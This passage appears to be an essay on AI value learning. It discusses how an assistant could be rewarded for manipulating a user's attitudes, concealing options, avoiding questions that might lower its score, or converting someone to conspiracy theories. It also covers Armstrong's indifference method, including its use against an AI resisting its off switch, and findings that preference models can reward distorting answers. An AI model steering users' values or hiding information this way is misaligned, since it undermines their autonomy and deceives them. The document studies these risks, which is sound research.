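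People who haven't had an experience may still recognise some of what others have learned from it. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value that the researchers called "Informed Autonomy". As more participants gave their judgements, this value rose in a ranking that followed chains of arrows through the graph, although it fell slightly in a count of direct votes. If outsiders can recognise such values, Nora could learn something about neighbourliness from those who already care about it. But this result covers only one value in one scenario, and agreement doesn't prove that the experienced group was right.

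Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to bias from the language model and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway participants. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change in values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. One useful test would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If they approved of that change too, their answers would be better evidence of how persuasive the stories are than of which values are wiser.

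### Thicker descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues for *thick models of value*. These models include some account of what a value is and how values relate to one another, whereas an ordinary preference ranking can contain anything that affects a choice. For example, someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same in either case.

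Economists have tried to correct rankings by leaving out choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or by asking what people would prefer with full information. According to Edelman and colleagues, these corrections depend on judgements from outside the ranking about which conditions to exclude and what counts as full information. A learner also needs a theory of value to decide what to ask, because it can't ask about every possible comparison. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, it has to identify that a choice between telling the truth and being kind might reveal this.

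For the desired-values rule, the most useful part of the proposal is its way of assessing changes in what people value. A new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it resolves a conflict between two values. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which could explain when honesty or tact should take priority. A learner that recorded such reasons, which the number $t_i$ does not contain, could ask Nora what her present attitude to her neighbours leaves out. If she said that it ignored how much they relied on one another, that would be a reason for her wish, and the learner could discuss it with her.

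But this test may give the wrong result for Larry, who thinks that desiring women would correct a serious error in him.

Thick models could also be too selective for the endorsement rule. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fleeting fads and addictions. Owen's liking for westerns is only a taste, but he would reasonably expect his assistant to consider it on a Friday night. A designer could keep tastes in a separate category, but would still have to decide how much they should count against values. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, so their proposal adds a way to describe attitudes but doesn't show that a learner could detect them reliably.

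### What people do about desires they disown

People sometimes act on their attitudes towards their own desires, for example by making the desires harder to satisfy. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied this in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

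Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that about 42 per cent of participants wanted no change in their phone use at the start, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. The researchers then let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the following day and usually couldn't be overridden at once. Participants got no reward for setting limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, a 16 per cent reduction.

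Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. At 22 minutes less use a day, that is about 55 cents per hour avoided. Armstrong's scheme for combining preferences requires a measure of how strong a higher-order attitude is. What people will pay is a rough measure, though two people who value avoiding an hour of use equally may not be able to afford the same amount.

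Setting a limit on an activity is better evidence that a person disowns her desire for it than complaining is, because the limit takes away something she will want tomorrow. Someone who pays to lock herself out of Instagram shows the resistance that matters on Frankfurt's later account. A learner still has to assume that people limit the activities they want to do less, because the theorem about planners and reward functions applies to setting limits as much as to scrolling.

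Participants in the survey said how much they would ideally have changed their phone use, and someone who answered, say, "30 per cent less" didn't disown phone use altogether. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19 per cent thought they made them worse. These answers therefore suit the version of the endorsement rule that counts the smaller of the current weight and the wanted weight. But the question was about time, and a person may want to spend less time on something without wanting to enjoy it any less.

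The experiment also shows that a person's current weights depend on recent habits. Another randomly chosen group was paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than they otherwise would have, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. An assistant would estimate Owen's interest in videos as lower just after a busy month than after he had spent a week in bed with a cold.

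Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 for 13 per cent, so the average would be a poor estimate for Owen.

The estimate also depends on the normative assumption that a person's earlier choice is the right standard. Allcott and colleagues say that people have a self-control problem when they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. This is a sensible way to study smoking or scrolling, but the experiment can't show that the earlier choice deserves more authority. On a relaxed Sunday afternoon, Owen might plan a week without videos because he has forgotten how tired he is on Thursdays.

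The results also call for caution because the experiment took place in 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the participants had chosen to join it. The surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that just offering the limits would have had a smaller effect. Short videos have also become much more popular since then, so Owen's habit may differ from the ones the researchers measured.

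Both rules disregard disowned desires, so even a perfect measure of those desires wouldn't settle which rule to follow. To see where the rules disagree, a researcher would have to ask what people want to care about. The same survey found that exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement were among the activities people most often thought they did too little or too much of. Presumably few thought they exercised too much. But someone who wishes she exercised more may value her health, which the endorsement rule already counts. The desired-values rule would make a difference if she also wished she loved running for its own sake.

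### Designers' own values

Looking for a person's authentic attitudes is a problematic way for a learner to resolve conflicts among them, because people's own values affect what they see as authentic in others. The psychologists Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that observers tend to identify a person's true self with whatever the observers themselves think is good.

Suppose two designers are deciding what a learner should do for Larry. One sees nothing wrong with his attraction to Ted, and takes the attraction to be the real Larry and his shame to be a product of his upbringing. The other thinks the attraction is sinful, so she takes his faith to be the real Larry and the attraction to be a temptation. Both could sincerely claim to respect who he is, but their learners would give him opposite advice.

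The psychologists' finding is about how observers judge, so it can't show which designer is right about Larry or which rule a learner should follow. But it makes agreement among designers less reassuring, because designers who share a moral outlook may all identify the same attitude as authentic for reasons that have little to do with the user.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that any division of a person's behaviour into values and biases also reflects whoever made the division, including their cultural background. They cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Letting the user decide doesn't remove the problem, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

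Designers can at least check what their test of authenticity depends on. Suppose Martin feels an immediate distrust of foreigners, is ashamed of it, and learned that shame from the people around him. His attitudes have much the same structure as Larry's. If a learner treats Larry's attraction as authentic and Martin's distrust as a bias, it must be using something besides that structure. Most people would want it to treat the two men differently, and there are good moral reasons to do so. But the designer should tell users that the learner applies a moral standard, so that they don't mistake its judgment for a finding about who they really are.

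## What happens when the learner can change the attitudes it follows

An assistant that talks to Owen every evening can change his opinions of his videos as well as learn them, and both rules can reward it for changing them.

### How each rule rewards a change of mind

In the earlier free-evening example, Owen gives short videos a weight of 5 but disowns them. Under the endorsement rule, his assistant can therefore score at most 3, by suggesting time with his family. If it talks him out of disowning the videos, it can score 5 by suggesting them, even if he likes them no more than before and still doesn't approve of them.

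The endorsement rule also gives the assistant a reason to avoid awkward questions. Owen has never asked himself whether he should like westerns, which he weights at 4.5. Suppose there is a one in five chance that he would disown them if he thought about it, which would leave an evening with his family as the best option. Prompting him to think about it would lower the assistant's expected score from 4.5 to 4.2:

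$$0.8\times 4.5+0.2\times 3=4.2$$

Helen's assistant would have a similar reason not to show her how much weight she gives to English-sounding surnames.

Under the desired-values rule, the novel gives the best score, 4, but reading it takes a free evening and some concentration. Suppose the assistant convinces Owen that he ought to care about chess puzzles, at a weight of 6. It can then send him a puzzle whenever he has five minutes, and it scores 6 even if he never enjoys one, because the formula for $D$ leaves out his current weights. It is probably easier to make someone want to care about something than to make them care about it, so this rule may be the easier of the two to exploit.

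These incentives arise when the assistant scores each evening by the attitudes Owen has at the time. A designer could make it use today's attitudes permanently, but then it would have an incentive to keep him from changing. Suppose joining a reading group would raise fiction's weight from 0.5 to 4. Owen would start spending his evenings on novels instead of with his family. By today's weights, an evening of fiction scores 0.5 and an evening with his family scores 3. An assistant that followed the endorsement rule with those weights would score 2.5 lower per evening, so it would do better not to mention the group. The desired-values rule has the same problem. If Owen came to think his wish to read was snobbish, he would go back to evenings with his family. By today's wishes, those evenings score 3 and reading scores 4, so the assistant would have a reason to shield him from that thought.

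Petersen calls one form of this problem *thinkful wishing*, in which people adjust what they want to fit what they can get, as Elster's fox did when it stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. The name reverses wishful thinking, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they want. Petersen expects AI-VL, Bostrom's design for a value learner, to come under pressure to do the same, because its plans score better if its utility function rates easily reached worlds highly. He cites Everitt and Hutter's work on a related design, which has an incentive to steer its evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. They proposed a fix but worried that it might not work in general.

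An assistant could think wishfully by misreading Owen's attitudes, and more evidence might then correct the mistake. But if the assistant changes Owen's attitudes to fit the reading that suits it, that reading becomes true and further evidence will confirm it.

### Armstrong's indifferent learner

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studied how a learner's present values can influence which values it acquires. In his example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a human which is right before it acts.

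If the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values, it won't ask. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth $0.5\times 3=1.5$. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, and an even chance that it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. An agent that judged its later actions by its later values would expect a value of 2 from asking, so it would ask.

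But using later values creates another problem when the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it already knows that the human will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided between cake and death, and it scores 1.5 by causing three deaths. It therefore prefers not to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up something to get the same answer. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*.

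To prevent it, he proposes a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics:

$$E\big(P(C(u)\mid a)\big)=P(C(u))$$

Here $C(u)$ means that the utility function $u$ is correct, and $a$ is any action the agent can take. The agent can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. If it knew the human would say "cake", it would have to favour cake already.

This still leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and wants to avoid learning that the right option is the harder one. Learning this would leave cake and death equally likely to be right, so it would satisfy the condition, but it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and suspects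 it may be too strict to be useful.

Owen's assistant breaks the condition by arguing with him about videos if the correct utility function depends on what he thinks at the end of the month. Armstrong's later suggestion that a learner should rely on data it can't influence avoids this problem, because no argument can change what Owen thought before he installed the assistant. The drawback is that nothing Owen learns this month would affect which utility function is correct.

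Armstrong's other remedy is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. He had earlier used the idea to stop an AI from resisting its off switch. When the agent changes from utility function $u$ to $v$, its score becomes

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The second term removes what the agent expects to gain from its new values. The third adds what it would have expected from its old values if the change had failed. (Armstrong sends the instruction to change through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that a failed change is possible.) If Owen stops disowning his videos, the assistant expects $5-5+3=3$, which is what it would have had anyway. It gains nothing by persuading him, and nothing by keeping him as he is.

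An indifferent assistant could still change Owen by accident. It would tell a joke about people who fret over their phones if that made the family evening slightly more pleasant, even if the joke would also end his objection to videos. It would also neglect values he is about to acquire, since Armstrong accepts that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The day before Owen took up fiction, it might sell his novels to pay for a slightly better family dinner. The agent also has no particular reason to maintain its updating mechanism. Armstrong wants it to accept only legitimate changes, so the designer has to specify which changes are legitimate.

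### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a general model of the problem. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how a person judges the AI's behaviour, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. The AI maximises a total over $H$ steps:

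$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the AI's action at step $t$. The designer still has to choose which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea now and would score the first exposure at −100. But exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scored each later exposure at 100. If each exposure is scored by the attitudes Bob holds at that step, the total is 100 after three exposures, and an AI that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. The scores alone aren't enough to show that this is wrong, because they could also describe an AI that played Bob symphonies, where he hated the first concert and was later glad that he had gone. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify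 the right objective.

They compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or serve an old ambition that now makes the person miserable |
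| Natural shifts | The person's at each step, as it would have been without the AI | Can't value improvements the AI makes possible, and may still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with the AI barred from affecting how it develops | May allow little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward quick influence such as clickbait |
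| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state the designer picks | Requires a moral judgement about which state is correct, and may lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every cognitive state the person could reach | May allow only inaction |

Final reward fails much as the endorsement rule did with Owen's videos. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries is easier than continuing to encourage her. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant influenced her. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge the models' answers after reading them.

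Following initial reward may not be safer, because it can push people away from the attitudes it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would motivate him to become one. It would keep encouraging him after he came to hate the life, for the sake of what he used to want.

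Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a version of the privileged objective in which the improved person is the judge. ParetoUD, one of the researchers' own proposals, allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. The Owen who disowns his videos would presumably veto a campaign to change his mind. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only inaction.

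This table applies to both the endorsement rule and the desired-values rule. A designer who uses either $E$ or $D$ as the reward function still has to decide whether to apply it to Owen's attitudes at the start, at each step or at the end.

The designer also can't avoid the problem just by making the assistant plan less far ahead. Suppose reconciling Owen to his videos would take ten evenings of argument, each scoring 0. The assistant would give up 30 points and then gain 2 an evening, so it would break even after another 15 evenings. It would leave him alone if it planned a week ahead, but start arguing if it planned two months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two cognitive states and one irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours the change over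 a long enough period. But some harmful influence increases reward only in the short term. Clickbait attracts attention at once but later makes people trust the recommendations less, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

### Asking people at the end

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people's preferences and proposes limits on how they do it. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Higher-order attitudes belong to the identity layer, so Owen's interest in videos and his wish to lose it are in different layers. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints.

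One constraint, *reflective endorsement*, concerns how the person judges events afterwards:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that has happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end, and $\varepsilon$ is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person looks back and thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. An evening that felt like hard work at the time can pass this test. But if an assistant spends a year coaxing Owen into accepting his videos, he may look back with no dissatisfaction, because the coaxing also shaped the attitudes he looks back with. Beth's case, in which her dean had her brainwashed into loving long hours, would pass too.

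The other four constraints are meant to catch cases like these, but they leave large gaps.

*Inner coherence* limits disagreement between the layers. The learner could satisfy it equally well by persuading Owen to accept his videos or by helping him lose interest in them, because either would end the disagreement.

*Epistemic integrity* prevents the AI from making people's factual errors worse. The assistant couldn't tell Owen that videos improve his memory, but it could truthfully mention every evening that plenty of sensible people watch them.

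*Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping people's options open when the AI is unsure what they want. This approach would help Owen if the assistant recognised that he was divided, but an assistant that had already reconciled him to his videos would have less reason to be unsure what he wanted.

*Bounded influence* is the most direct safeguard. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, lessons from a human tutor. It limits both the difference at any moment and the sum of the differences over time.

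A lasting change adds more to the total the earlier it happens. If an assistant shifts someone's preferences by 1 in the first week of a year and the shift lasts, it uses up 52 units, but the same shift in the last week uses only 1. An AI optimising for a favourable verdict at the end would therefore do best to shift the person's preferences shortly before they gave it.

Even a tight limit would not protect Owen under the endorsement rule, because the rule gives a value no weight if he disowns it and full weight if he doesn't. If he only faintly wishes to be rid of his videos, a tiny change in attitude could make him tolerate them and raise their weight from 0 to 5. The version that counts the smaller of the current and wanted weights is safer. If the assistant raised the weight he wanted videos to have from 0 to 0.5, they would count for 0.5, and an evening with his family would still come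 first.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves open which baselines and limits to use, and describes the choice as partly moral. It also says that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since protecting people's agency may require changing those preferences.

### Earlier selves and later selves

If the learner can easily get the later self's approval, it could instead consult the earlier self, or require both to approve. The examples above show which changes each test would allow, assuming that each change succeeded.

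| Change | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Owen accepts his videos | Objects | Approves |
| Jane comes to love music | Approves | Approves |
| Larry loses his attraction to Ted | Approves | Approves |
| Scrooge becomes generous | Objects | Approves |
| Derek becomes a poet | Approves | Objects |

Requiring only the later self's approval would allow all of these changes except Derek's. Requiring only the earlier self's approval would rule out what happens to Owen, but it would also rule out Scrooge's reform and let Derek enter a life he hates. Requiring both gives better results for Owen and Derek but still blocks Scrooge's reform. It also can't help Larry, who approves at the start because he is ashamed and at the end because he has been converted.

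Whether the learner counts the earlier self as approving of the change also depends on which of the two rules it uses. A learner that followed the endorsement rule would count Jane as objecting, because her present weights rank the exam summary above listening to the symphony. If it instead used the weights she wants to have, it would count her as approving, since those rank listening higher.

It makes more sense to let the earlier self's considered wishes about changing determine what an assistant may try to bring about, and to let the later self stop it. Jane's assistant may then help her with music because she asked for help, but it must stop if she comes to resent the concerts. Owen's assistant must not try to change his attitude to videos, because he never wanted it to. Scrooge's assistant must not try to reform him, but it shouldn't turn the ghosts away either.

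Later verdicts would also be more informative if the learner stopped its influence and waited before asking for them. When Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use their phones less, the effect faded over the following weeks. If Owen's assistant stopped mentioning videos for three months and he began to mind them again, that would suggest the assistant had caused his earlier contentment. But if he still didn't mind them, that would prove little, since a thorough change might last without the assistant reinforcing it.

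### When a change of values is legitimate

Freezing people's attitudes isn't a realistic way to avoid manipulation. In *1. Premise one*, part of a LessWrong series on value change, Ammann (2023) argues that people have limited minds and regularly meet situations they have never considered, so they sometimes have to form new values. Owen had no view about letting a machine plan his evenings until he owned one that could. Ammann also argues that people's values could often have developed differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. Whoever influences such a child helps determine the adult's values.

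Ammann describes several ways that values can change. A new value may replace an old one, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian after changing her mind about the moral status of animals. It may instead be added to the existing values, as it would if Nora came to care about her neighbours and still loved films. Or the person may refine a value, for example by extending honesty from not lying to not misleading people.

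Adding a value can be just as convenient for a learner as replacing one. Neither formula contains negative weights, so adding a value can never lower the score of any option. Rescaling the weights so that they always added up to 1 would remove this incentive, but it would reward the assistant for narrowing people's interests. In the original example, Owen wants family to count for 3 and fiction for 4, so the novel would score about 0.57 after rescaling. If he wanted only fiction, it would score 1.

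The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. A designer who wants to stay neutral has to judge legitimacy by how the change came about, because the answer to whether the new value is good would depend on whether the old or the new values were used to judge it. A plausible requirement is that the person directs the process and can slow it down, stop it or change its course.

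Jane meets this requirement, since she chose her class and can drop it. Beth doesn't, because she didn't know anyone was changing her. Many cases involving recommendations fall in between. If Owen's assistant keeps suggesting westerns until he thinks about little else, nobody forced him to watch them, and he could have turned them off. But he never set out to become an enthusiast, and each suggestion may have made the next one harder to resist.

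The requirement has drawbacks. Scrooge doesn't direct his own reform, because the ghosts arrive uninvited and won't leave when he asks. People also have good reason to choose some changes that include a step they can't undo, such as becoming a parent. For those changes, the requirement could apply to the decision to take the step, but not to everything that follows.

Applied to the endorsement rule, the requirement would stop the assistant from campaigning against Owen's dislike of his habit. It would also count against hiding the reading group from him, because he can't direct a change if the assistant conceals where it might start. The case is harder if Owen himself asks whether an hour of videos a night is really so bad. An honest answer might reassure him, and the change would then be legitimate. But the assistant would gain 2 points an evening if he felt reassured, so he would have good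 reason to doubt its honesty. The assistant therefore needs something like Armstrong's indifference as well as a test of legitimacy.

Under the desired-values rule, a person's wish to change can permit an assistant to help, provided that the assistant didn't produce the wish. Jane wanted to love music before she asked for help. Owen's wish to care about chess puzzles came from his assistant, so it shouldn't count until he has had time to consider it without encouragement. The assistant would need to record when each wish appeared and what it had been telling him at the time. Larry's case remains a problem because he may join a programme voluntarily and be free to leave, and a test of how people change can't detect that they have been ashamed since childhood of something harmless.

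A learner could also exploit having many legitimate changes to choose from. Suppose Owen asks for a new hobby. His assistant could introduce him honestly to any of a hundred, and he could give up any of them. If the assistant gets more reward when his tastes are easy to satisfy, it will start with the least demanding hobby, and he may never hear about the others. So even if every step is legitimate, the assistant has a lot of influence over what he comes to want, which is another reason not to reward it for the result.

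### Value judgements in real conversations

Owen's assistant is imaginary, but people already ask chatbots what they should value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models sorted the conversations so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading users' messages.

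They looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They define a distorted value judgement as one that isn't authentic to the person's own values, meaning their deeper principles rather than passing preferences. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's deeper principles, they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this arises when a user hands moral judgement over to the chatbot. A moderate case might be someone who regularly asks whether they are a good person, and a severe case might be someone who trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

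Severe cases of this kind occurred in one in ten thousand to one in a thousand conversations. Across all types of distortion, the potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In some conversations, the chatbot called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what mattered to them.

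This would be a serious problem for a value learner. If Owen asks his assistant whether he should be ashamed of his videos and adopts its answer, the assistant will later find that view in his messages. It may then treat the view as independent evidence of what he endorses and end up following its own opinion. The same could happen under the desired-values rule if he asked what sort of person he should want to be.

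In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. They then tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and provides a reward signal for training chatbots. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher. Developers now also train chatbots on material generated from written specifications or constitutions, but human feedback remains central. Training on approval could therefore reward this kind of influence even if nobody intended it, though Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may also reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else.

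The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distortion of value judgements.

That last result is less reassuring than it may seem, because the researchers relied on signs such as regret or resentment to detect distorted value judgements or actions. People show these signs only if they still hold the values that the chatbot led them away from. Someone whose values had changed completely, like Alice once she was content with fast food, would have nothing to regret. The researchers think their figures are probably a lower bound, partly because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to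 tell it.

Conversations from one week can't show whether anyone's values changed. In a longer study, researchers could ask people which of their values they endorse and which other values they want to have, then randomly give some of them an assistant. A year later, they could ask both groups again and show the participants their original answers. If the assistant users had changed more than the others, and in directions they had originally said they didn't want, that would be evidence that the assistant had influenced them, even if they were all happy with the result.
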